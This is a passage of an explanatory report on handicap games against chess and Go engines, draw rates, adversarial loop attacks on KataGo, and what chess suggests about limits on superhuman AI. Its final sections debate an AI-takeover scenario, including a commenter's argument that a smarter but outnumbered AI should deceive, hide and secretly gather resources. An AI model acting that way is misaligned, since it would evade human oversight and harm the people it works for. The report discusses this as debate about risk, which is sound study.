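Readers of the experiment suggested two reasons. One was that Stockfish's developers tune it for normal chess rather than positions without a queen. The other was that Stockfish chooses moves by assuming its opponent will reply well, which gives little useful guidance in a lost position. No move can make the position's value any worse, so every legal move counts as perfect play, and the engine may pick one that merely delays the loss against an expert. One reader described endings in which Stockfish moved its king away to postpone checkmate, which left its other pieces undefended and made the win easier for its opponent.

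### How Leela learned to play a piece down

Later work on Leela tested both explanations. Its developers began with the contempt setting, which makes Leela play as if its opponent were weaker. For knight odds, they suggested settings for a player rated 2700 with a 250-point advantage. These settings gave Leela a reasonable opening and kept it from exchanging pieces too readily.

The setting worked badly when a bishop was missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishop were still there, and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by its absence. Part of the problem was therefore that the positions were unfamiliar.

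Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman and a fellow developer, Kolby Mcgowan, explained the method in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The volunteers started from a strong existing network and generated 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela played a piece down against networks trained to imitate people. The two sides never swapped colours, so the new network learned how to play a piece down with one colour and how people play with the other. Its search could then look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

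Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares knight-odds matches before and after this change. In March 2024, Leela with contempt alone lost to the grandmaster David Navara, winning two games, losing six and drawing two. In December 2024, Leela with the new network beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, winning six games, losing one and drawing seven. In the games with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, a difference of about 430 Elo, though from only 16 games. From the normal starting position, Leela would probably have won nearly every game in both years.

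The next improvement changed how Leela searches. Leela normally examines one continuation after another, returning most often to the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. If it searches long enough, it finds the opponent's best reply to a trap and rejects the trap, even if hardly any human would find that reply.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way around this. At each of the opponent's turns, the search works normally until it has examined a set number of continuations. It then fixes each reply's share of the search and keeps sampling in those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. Leela keeps searching deeper for its own best moves, while its model of the opponent stays fallible.

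Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table shows the percentage of wins.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela won less often when it examined 20,000 positions than 800, though the extra search would have made it stronger in normal chess. Changing how the search treated the opponent's replies more than tripled its wins at 20,000 positions. So the readers who blamed Stockfish's assumptions about its opponent were right that such assumptions can badly hurt an engine's results in odds games.

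Joshi reports that the change was worth about 150 Elo against people online. It also made Leela blunder at times, because the frozen replies could leave out something important. According to Mcgowan, newer versions run part of each search in the ordinary way to catch these blunders, but the search still eventually finds the replies that refute Leela's own tricks.

These results also limit what we can infer from odds games about an engine's general strength. From the scores in Joshi's first column alone, one would conclude that Leela plays better with 800 positions than with 20,000. A handicap lets the results vary again, but it also changes which skills matter.

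### Grandmasters with an extra piece

In March 2025, just after the upgrade to search-contempt, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a player would need to break even with Leela when each side has five minutes plus three seconds per move. With Leela playing White, the estimates were about 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds. Magnus Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131, though Lichess ratings run well above FIDE's. By the Elo formula, he would score about 40% at knight odds.

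titotal's blitz rating was 1,350 points below the break-even level at queen odds. titotal mentioned no time limit, and unlimited time would help, but a score of 90% against this engine looks very unlikely.

Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier, the best engine was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz at knight odds, and people would have considered queen odds a joke.

Leela's results since the start of 2025 include the following. The times are those given to the human players.

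| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s per move | 3½ out of 8 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8½ out of 9 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14 out of 16 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½ out of 14 |
| February to December 2025 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44½ out of 59 |
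| November 2025 | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 out of 34 |

The first two rows show how much thinking time matters. Benjamin, a former US champion then rated 2473, won the match with an hour per game. Caruana, the world number two, managed one draw in nine games with three minutes each. Kaufman gave both scores in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a 2025 forum thread.

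Leela moved almost instantly against Benjamin. After losing two of the first three games, it got a 50% larger search limit and then won one and drew four, though Kaufman cautioned that this might be coincidence. More computing power might therefore have reduced the human advantage at slow time controls.

Kaufman wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura was surprised to lose the rook-odds match. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help more, and he even had White in eight of the 14 games. In the starting position, a rook is worth only about one pawn more than a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The conventional difference of two pawns is based on endgame values. The smaller difference is consistent with titotal's difficulty in using the extra rook.

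The organisers of the Jerusalem event offered prize money and gathered the players in one place to rule out cheating. Leela won 18 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. The players who beat Leela all scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which uses Stockfish to judge how well a player's moves preserve their winning chances. Some players scored 90–92% and still lost. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake made the game close.

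Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2321 in these slow games and 2909 in blitz against grandmasters in the world top 50. The difference of nearly 600 points mostly reflects how much better people play when they have time to think. For slow games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

Even one extra second per move can matter in a handicap game. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, March 2026) described a contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without one knight. The first titled player to win a 30-game series would receive $300. With three minutes per game and no extra time per move, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. After the organisers added one second per move, Leela's performance fell by more than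 100 Elo, although players had also gained experience by then. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave a winning player over a minute of extra time in a typical game. Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was the only player to outscore Leela.

There must be a limit to what an engine can achieve this way. A lone king cannot checkmate anyone, and any competent player can win with a king and queen against it. With enough extra material, a careful defender can exchange pieces until the position is almost that simple. How much is enough depends on the defender's skill and time. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggested that ten minutes plus five seconds per move would make knight odds about even for Nakamura. Another forum member doubted that seven more minutes could make up the 338 Elo gap implied by Nakamura's 14–2 loss. The Jerusalem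 results make Kaufman's suggestion more plausible, since they imply a much larger gain from blitz to slow chess.

### Two stones from KataGo

Go players have long used handicaps to even out games. The two sides take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and the weaker player, who takes Black, may start with several stones already in place.

KataGo's training includes some preparation for such games. It learns by playing itself, and in some games one side can search up to eight times as much as the other, with both sides informed of the difference. The side with more search learns to seek positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes, while the side with less learns to keep the game simple. In the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020), KataGo's developer explained that the weaker side always plays as well as it can.

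KataGo uses the same network to play both sides, so if it finds a trick that works too well, it also learns to avoid it. This encourages general ways of using an advantage in search, whereas Leela's odds networks learn specifically from opponents that imitate people. KataGo also tries to maximise its score, not just its chance of winning, which helps it in handicap games, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. A program that maximises only its chance of winning can barely distinguish between moves when they all seem to lose.

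KataGo's results against professionals are less extensive than Leela's. *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, a forum discussion, mentions that the professional Yoonyoung lost every game in a series, mostly with three extra stones, and that Choi Cheolhan won with two. An informal 2023 estimate was that the best players would need three or four stones for an even match.

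In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. Lantz explains in *Go Lives* that Shin, as Black, placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and that KataGo got only half a point in compensation instead of the usual seven or so. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

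The handicap gave Shin an estimated lead of 18½ points and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. That figure is presumably based on both sides playing equally well from there. KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and most observers thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. After losing the first game, Shin won the second by 4½ points in nearly five hours, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

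Shin won the third game by 11½ points, largely by avoiding fights and taking secure territory. This is like trading pieces in chess when you have an extra queen, since the side that is ahead in either game wants fewer complications. Three games are too few to establish the right handicap precisely, but they suggest that two stones are now nearly enough for the best human with plenty of time.

### Would the same methods beat a top engine?

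Leela almost certainly starts its odds games in lost positions. If so, every half point it scores has to come from a decisive error by its opponent. Leela scored 8½ points in nine games against Caruana, so his errors lost him at least 8½ points, or almost one per game. Even games don't reveal how many such errors a grandmaster would make with a winning position, because the engine wins too early.

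These scores measure headroom by the points engines win from people, and they show that engines still had a lot of room to improve long after results in even games stopped showing progress. The Leela Chess Zero project expects its odds engines to keep improving much faster than standard chess engines can. In December 2025, a larger network for queen odds added about 50 Elo in tests against other programs.

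This doesn't mean anyone could win many points from today's best engines. A strong engine with an extra queen would give Leela far fewer chances than a person would in a three-minute game, and in a balanced position the engine would usually find a move that holds the draw.

Kaufman disagreed with a forum member who thought that Leela's odds play worked mainly because people fall for tricks. He argued that keeping pieces on the board makes sense against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In the developers' tests, the odds engines were far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs that imitate people. Kaufman thought they were also clearly better against traditional engines, though by a smaller margin. These comparisons are between two ways of playing with a handicap, so they don't show that either would save a lost position against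 Stockfish.

Joshi's experiments with normal chess show that expecting too many mistakes from an opponent can lower the draw rate by making play worse. Leela played itself from the normal starting position, examining 1,000 positions per move. With ordinary search, most games were draws. When Joshi froze each side's model of its opponent after five to eight continuations, about half the games had a winner, and when the model froze after one, more than 70% did. Joshi attributes the drop in draws to both sides choosing moves that work against weak opponents but may be unsound.

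## Do games without draws leave more room for skill?

Joshi made draws rarer by making Leela play worse. Some games have rules that prevent draws, so we can use them to check whether draws are what stops results at the top of chess from showing skill.

In Go, Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi. Komi usually includes a half point, such as 6.5 or 7.5, while the score on the board is normally a whole number, so one player almost always wins. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts Go's draw rate at practically zero for this reason.

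### The same colour wins every time

Fair komi is the value at which two perfect players would draw. Nordic Go Dojo's *Is ‘fair’ komi necessarily an integer?* puts it at probably 7 points under Chinese rules and 6 or 7 under Japanese rules, though nobody has proved this for the full 19×19 board.

Suppose that in Go, perfect play gives Black a 7-point lead before komi, the points White receives for moving second. With a komi of 6.5, Black wins by half a point, and with 7.5, White does. If two perfect players played 100 games at 7.5 and swapped colours after each one, White would win every game and each player would win 50. There would be no draws, but each result would depend only on who had White.

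The extra half point of komi doesn't help a better player stand out either. Suppose a perfect player faces an opponent who makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of the games where one is possible. With a komi of 7, every game starts level, so the opponent can make such a mistake as either colour, and each one turns a draw into a loss, which loses half a point. With 7.5, a mistake turns a win into a loss, which loses a whole point, but the opponent can make one only as White, because Black starts in a lost position.

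| The perfect player's average score | Komi 7 | Komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With White | (1 + p)/2 | 1 |
| With Black | (1 + p)/2 | p |
| Over both colours | (1 + p)/2 | (1 + p)/2 |

The bottom row is the formula we used for chess. If p is 10%, the perfect player leads by 35 Elo with or without draws. In practice, komi may change p a little because a player who is behind takes more risks, but the half point by itself adds no headroom in results.

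### From 7×7 to the full board

KataGo's own figures come close to this on small boards. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, by KataGo's developer, lightvector, gives the program's estimates of Black's winning chances, counting a tie as half a win. The estimates come from searching the empty board, but lightvector thinks they reflect the results of KataGo's training games against itself fairly directly.

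Under Chinese rules, the players divide all the points on the board. A 19×19 board has 361 points, so the margin is odd if every point belongs to someone. Raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 changes the result only when Black is exactly 7 points ahead, and those games would be draws at a komi of 7. Subtracting the estimate at 7.5 from the one at 6.5 therefore gives a rough draw rate for a komi of 7. The last column of the table shows this difference for four board sizes.

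| Board | Fair komi | Black wins, komi half a point lower | Black's score at fair komi | Black wins, komi half a point higher | Implied draws at fair komi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 9 | 99% | 50% | 2% | 97% |
| 9×9 | 7 | 70% | 41% | 13% | 57% |
| 13×13 | 7 | 60% | 45% | 31% | 29% |
| 19×19 | 7 | 56% | 49% | 41% | 15% |

The middle estimates fit this reading. On the 9×9 board, for instance, 13% wins and 57% draws would give Black a score of 41.5%.

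In 7×7 Go, half-point changes in komi determine whether the same program, playing at the same strength, produces almost all Black wins, almost all draws or almost all White wins. Its results are close to the outcome ceiling in all three cases, but only one has a high draw rate.

On the full 19×19 board, by contrast, about 85% of games would have a winner even at the fair komi, and colour decides few of them. lightvector attributes most of this to the larger board and longer games, which leave more room for the score to swing. The training games also used only 200 to 1,000 simulations per move, and lightvector expected half a point to have a larger effect in serious matches. A stronger program should therefore move the 19×19 figures towards those for smaller boards.

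Results between different programs on the 9×9 board suggest that draws become more common as programs get stronger. *Hundred and thirteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* reports 144 games at a komi of 7, with 67 wins for Black, 72 for White and 5 draws. In May 2020, much stronger programs met on a server that also allowed draws. In *Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9* (Coulom, 2020), KataGo's developer gave its record against its three top rivals as "something like 48-52-1", which seems to mean 48 wins, 52 draws and one loss. If so, about half the games were drawn, compared with 3% in the earlier tournament, but KataGo still won nearly all the games that weren't drawn.

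In one game on that server, according to Coulom, Crazy Stone sacrificed a stone, and its opponent, a program called Aya, could have kept the draw by recapturing. Aya captured a different stone instead, and Crazy Stone used the sacrificed stone as a threat in the decisive fight 18 moves later.

Other mistakes on the 9×9 board may remain undiscovered. KataGo Opening Books' *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes one first move, the 3-4 point, that seemed playable even after hundreds of millions of positions had been analysed. A later network, trained specially for 9×9, found a reply that appears to win for White. This new assessment is also uncertain, and according to the site, its books almost certainly contain some deep misjudgements.

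### Counting points and stones

The margin of victory is a finer measure than the result. If we know the fair komi, we can write the bookkeeping from the start of the report in points:

Black's final lead on the board = fair komi − points lost through Black's errors + points lost through White's errors.

In Go, a player who wastes two points but still wins has not changed the result, but the winning margin is two points smaller. Margins also have a limit as a measure of skill, because two players who never wasted a point would always finish with Black 7 points ahead. Players should take longer to reach that limit than the one for wins and losses.

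The size of the scoring steps also matters, because smaller steps let smaller mistakes change the result. The margin usually changes two points at a time under Chinese rules but can change by one under Japanese rules. In one 9×9 position, KataGo Opening Books lists 14 or 15 White replies that seem to hold the draw under Chinese-style scoring, but only 8 under Japanese rules.

Margins are informative only if the players are trying to maximise them. A program designed only to win may give away points when it is safely ahead and gamble when it is behind. *KataGo 7 komi self-play games* reports eight games in which an enthusiast guided KataGo against itself, apparently on the full board. One was a tie, and another ended with a margin of about 72 points. The loser need not have made 72 points' worth of ordinary mistakes, because gambling when behind can turn a small deficit into a large one.

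Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, therefore trained a 9×9 program to aim for a high score, which they treat as a way to aim for perfect play. The program reached superhuman strength. KataGo's developer used komi for a similar purpose when training KataGo on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famously difficult Go problem. As Jane Street explains, the training set komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that losing even a few points could lose the game. Chess testers similarly choose unbalanced openings near the line between a win and a draw.

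The number of handicap stones needed for two players to score equally measures larger gaps in skill, much as time odds do for engines.

### How far did professionals think they were from perfect play?

Before strong programs existed, professionals could only guess how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player. In *Code Name* (xela, 2026), a forum thread, one member recalled some professionals claiming they would always win with three stones, or perhaps four. Another attributed a more careful estimate to Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, who was said to be unsure of the result with two stones, quite sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life with four. The members were recalling these claims decades later, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

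Google DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. Those scores are consistent with the old estimates, even though they shocked the Go world. Someone who needs two or three stones against a perfect player should lose nearly every even game to that player, and most even games to a program well short of perfection.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, later won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. At the 95% confidence level, that result implies a gap of at least 600 Elo. So the 2016 program was very far from perfect even though it was already too strong for one of the world's best players. Lee could not have shown this in even games, because he would have lost to either version.

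Handicap matches test the old estimates more directly. Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo suggested that two stones are nearly enough for the best human in slow games. Professionals did worse in a trial of fast games in April 2026, with five minutes plus three 30-second periods. By xela's count, they lost one game on time with three stones, won one with four, won one of three with five, and won both games with six.

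Go Seigen's estimate therefore looks reasonable for slow games, but only if KataGo is close to perfect, which we cannot determine from these matches. Handicap results can also overstate the gap between humans and perfect play, because a program that knows how people go wrong may be able to give more stones than a perfect player could. A contributor to *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019) guessed that professionals were "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil", where God is a player who never errs and the Devil is one who plays the best response to human players.

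Go professionals judged the value of the starting position well. Tournaments settled on komi of 6.5 and 7.5 before programs became strong, and KataGo's estimates of 6 or 7 are almost the same. People can judge this value accurately while playing several stones below perfection, because Black's and White's errors largely cancel out over many games. We saw the same in awari, where experts knew the game was a draw but greatly overestimated how well the programs played it.

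### One learning method, ten sets of rules

Draw rates in Go and chess are hard to compare because the players, the programs and the games all differ. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) kept the learning method fixed and changed only the rules. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and nine variants, for a million steps each. Each program then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. To keep the games from repeating, they chose each side's first ten moves partly at random.

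The table shows classical chess and four of the variants.

| Rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | White's score at 1 second | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns may also step backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Classical chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
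| Torpedo: pawns may always advance two squares | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

In classical chess, the share of games with a winner fell from about 12% to 2% when AlphaZero had sixty times as long to think. The draw rate rose with thinking time under all ten sets of rules tested, and White's advantage shrank. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, suggests, based on these results, that all the variants may be draws with perfect play and that some are harder to play well.

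AlphaZero drew about as often in Torpedo chess at one minute per move as in classical chess at one second. So a lower draw rate in one game than in another doesn't mean that its players are weaker or have thought less. If both games are theoretical draws, at least 10.6% of the Torpedo games and at least 2.1% of the classical games at one minute per move contained a decisive error. The rule change gave AlphaZero more ways to make mistakes, or made its mistakes easier to punish.

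Changing the players can affect the draw rate far more than changing the rules. At a no-castling chess tournament for human players in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games had a winner. Under the same rules, 3% of AlphaZero's games had a winner at one minute per move.

A variant like Torpedo could therefore reveal differences between today's engines for a while, but its draw rate would probably rise too as play improved. We can't tell from the study how soon, because AlphaZero played only copies of itself, which share its blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues also had no other strong players of these variants to compare it with, so they had to assume that it learned each one about equally well.

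In shogi, captured pieces change sides and can return to the board, so games don't simplify towards the end as they do in chess. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* credits this rule with giving shogi the lowest draw rate of any major board game. But the low rate doesn't show whether the best shogi engines are still improving. If the first player can force a win, two nearly perfect engines would each win when they moved first. Signs of a ceiling would be a first-player score that climbs towards 100% as engines improve, and new versions that no longer beat old ones over pairs of games with colours swapped.

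### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Go has few draws, and KataGo still falls short of perfect play, even though people almost never beat it in ordinary even games. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), the program played against an exact solver from positions where perfect play is known, and succeeded in 90.8% of matches.

The programs that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time exploited a much larger weakness. In their best-known attack, KataGo builds a closed loop of stones, which the attacker gradually surrounds. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack remained vulnerable.

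Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of dangerous positions, training it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none stopped new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the loop.

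As with the Connect Four agents, self-play can leave a mistake in place when neither side knows how to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be one of the easier games in which to fix such a problem, because the programs are extremely strong on average and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

No opponent can average more than 50% against a perfect player over equal numbers of games with each colour, because the perfect player wins every game with the favoured colour. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore proves that KataGo makes decisive errors, and makes them in nearly every game the attacker wins. These errors almost never show up in ordinary matches, so a high average score can hide a weakness that an amateur would spot. If KataGo won 99 games against strong conventional players and then lost one to the attacker, its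 score would still be 99%.

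## What have people concluded from chess about the limits of superhuman AI?

Programs have been better than people at chess for about two decades, so the game is often used as an example when people wonder how far AI could surpass humanity in general. Some conclude that extra intelligence soon stops helping, while others conclude that a clever enough machine would beat us at anything.

### The argument from draws

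Some people who doubt that AI will quickly leave humanity behind argue roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent chess players would draw all their games with each other.
2. A 100-point Elo lead means scoring 64%, so ratings must stop rising once nobody can win that often.
3. Other activities resemble chess in this respect.
4. Beyond some point, therefore, extra intelligence gains almost nothing.

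The first premise is plausible. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the LessWrong version of titotal's odds-game experiment, would not be surprised if players above some threshold nearly always drew, even if one were far more intelligent than the other. The second premise is roughly right for a pool made up only of such players.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, even for chess. Two equally strong players average half the points against each other in any game, whether they draw every time or never, so we can't use their results to predict how either would do against a weaker player. To measure how much greater intelligence helps, we need results between unequal players. Stockfish beats people almost every time, and an AI that could only draw with other AIs might likewise win every game against us.

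Draws also depend on the existence of a safe defence, which other contests may lack. If chess is a draw with perfect play, a player who makes no decisive errors can't be forced to lose. People know that this defence probably exists, but they still can't carry it out against an engine. Even if humanity had an equally safe policy against a superhuman AI, we would have to find it and follow it without a serious mistake.

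### The argument from diminishing returns

The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to question this. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, and chess algorithms had improved exponentially too. Yet the Elo ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years.

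If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its ability to design the next one. The post models this with an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, intelligence has grown roughly like T log T, barely faster than linearly. The post calls this very plausible, though not certain, and argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion should explain why machine design doesn't work this way.

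The trouble is that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. If E is a player's expected score and D the rating gap, the formula from the start of the report can be rearranged as

E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400).

The left side is the player's odds, the ratio of points won to points lost. Every 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when Elo rises linearly. If each doubling of computing power adds g Elo points, the odds are proportional to computing power raised to the power g/120. At 120 Elo points per doubling, doubling computing power doubles the odds, so returns, measured in odds, don't diminish.

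If a machine's speed at improving its successors follows the odds of winning rather than the Elo rating, with intelligence in place of computing power, the same kind of chess data leads to very different forecasts.

| Elo gained per doubling | Odds are proportional to | Growth of intelligence over time t |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | the fourth root of computing power | like t^1.33 |
| 60 | its square root | like t² |
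| 120 | computing power | exponential |
| 180 | computing power to the power 1.5 | infinite within a finite time |

Real engines fall in different rows. Gaviota gained 124 Elo from a doubling in the test described earlier, while Stockfish 14 gained 38 Elo from its first doubling.

So we can't infer from the straight line in the ratings whether to expect an explosion. The logarithm reply refutes the argument from chess, but it gives no reason to think that machine design follows the odds. The post also has an argument that doesn't depend on Elo. Computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold, and although people used it to find drugs and evaluate treatments, human health improved far more slowly.

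Evidence from AI development itself is more relevant than chess. In a 2026 note, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed a chart from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its AI development is automated. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects research to go the same way, because people will still do the work between the tasks they can specify and hand over to AI. This argument for slower growth applies only while people remain in the process. Narayanan treats a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, as a separate case that governments could regulate.

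### The argument from resources

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In Miles's view, there was no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because the weaker side can't expect to win. titotal's answer has this form:

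1. Stockfish is vastly better at chess than an ordinary player.
2. An ordinary player who starts a queen ahead can beat it.
3. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they would have far more resources than it did.
4. So it isn't obvious that the more intelligent side would win.

titotal qualifies this modest conclusion further. The experiment is very little help in judging what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict. An extra queen gives a side 30% more material, but a 30% advantage in numbers would certainly not be enough in a war, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But the AI could also be at an enormous disadvantage if the world's militaries united against it while it still needed people to supply its electricity and run its servers. titotal adds that a weaker AI under human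 control might help to defeat a stronger one.

As we saw, engines trained for odds games can now give a queen to players far stronger than titotal. Some material lead is always enough to beat an engine, but testing one that wasn't built for odds games can lead people to badly underestimate how much they need. People facing a rogue AI would probably have to guess how large an advantage they need, rather than learn it by losing thousands of harmless games, as chess players did.

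A more serious objection concerns the third premise. One LessWrong commenter argued that someone who is smarter than their opponent but has fewer resources should cooperate, find allies, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret. An AI that openly fought all of humanity from a weak position would be choosing worse than a person would in its place. A reader of titotal's blog made a similar point, that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. In chess, both players see the whole board and neither can postpone the game until they have more pieces.

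So the argument depends mostly on whether people would discover the AI in time, and it might fail to stay hidden. Another commenter doubted that an AI could locate every military bunker and nuclear submarine by thought alone, because calculation can't replace missing information.

Chess players also take turns, so an engine that has finished thinking must wait for its opponent. A commenter pointed out that in the real world, a much faster AI could make 1,000 moves for each of ours. This matters a lot for activities such as writing software or sending messages, but less when each move requires a factory, an experiment or somebody else's decision, because thinking faster doesn't make those finish sooner.

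Humanity also doesn't use its resources as a single player would. One commenter argued that skill often beats resources, since the Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but couldn't match its language models at the time. Another replied that China had not put all its money into the attempt. Both may be right. A chess player can use an extra queen from the first move, but governments and companies would first have to agree that there was a threat and decide who should act.

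### Winning without being better at everything

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI could defeat us without surpassing us in every respect. Its example is a type of position called a fortress, in which White has extra pieces but no way to make progress, and Black can hold the draw by moving the king back and forth. A person can see at once that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the draw under the fifty-move rule. According to the essay, Leela does no better.

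A reader explained that such positions are rare, so code to recognise them has not gained enough points in Stockfish's tests to justify the added complexity. The weakness hardly affects Stockfish's results. By analogy, an AI could fail at some tasks that people find easy and still win a contest for control of the future.

The analogy holds only if the weaker side can't steer the contest towards the stronger side's weakness. Nobody knows how to reach a fortress at will against Stockfish, but in Go, people learned to lead KataGo into the loop attack and beat it consistently. So whether a gap in an AI's abilities would protect anyone depends on how reliably people could exploit it and whether they had found it before they needed it.

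### Is chess too small to tell us anything?

Another reply to the argument from draws is that chess runs out of room for skill because the game is so small. A commenter on titotal's LessWrong post began with tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions and moves that anyone can draw against the most intelligent opponent imaginable. Intelligence matters more in chess because it has more of both, and the physical world has vastly more than chess. The commenter compared human performance in the physical world to that of a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets half the rules. Another commenter concluded that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive in the real world.

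This is a good reason not to treat chess draws as evidence of a limit elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to believe that skill keeps helping without limit in the real world, because a large number of possible situations doesn't by itself make skill valuable. On any square Chomp board larger than one square, the first player can win with the copying trick described earlier. A bigger board has far more positions but is no harder for that player. Skill is also useless in a lottery, however many possible outcomes it has.

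Chance can also outweigh a small advantage in skill when a contest is short. Suppose the better side has a 51% chance of winning each round, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest. The better side then wins a one-round contest 51% of the time, a 101-round contest about 58% of the time, and a 10,001-round contest about 98% of the time.

A third commenter argued that someone much more intelligent than a meteorologist would hardly do better at predicting the weather on a particular day a year from now, because tiny unknown details grow until they determine the outcome. The commenter also thought that a struggle for world domination might be too short and uncertain for intelligence to make much difference. In the real world, small changes to a plan also tend to change its results only slightly, so many plans close to the best one work about as well, just as most moves in some chess positions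 hold the draw.

But a long struggle may involve thousands of decisions, and small advantages add up over that many. A skilled player can also avoid the parts of a contest that chance decides. In the weather example, the commenter noted that controlling the weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. How much skill is worth in a field depends on how many decisions it involves and how strongly they affect results, and we can't infer either from the size of the world.

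### Are people already near the limit elsewhere?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, put forward the most developed argument that chess is misleading in the other direction. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, and expects its effects to unfold over decades. One section explains why they think victories in games create false expectations:

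1. Machines far outperform people at chess because people calculate slowly.
2. In most real tasks, fast calculation of this kind isn't what matters.
3. Many real tasks involve irreducible error, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random.
4. In some of these tasks, people are already close to that limit.

They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They emphasise self-interest because in many persuasion tests the subject has little or nothing to lose. In one study they discuss, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or donate a £20 bonus to charity.

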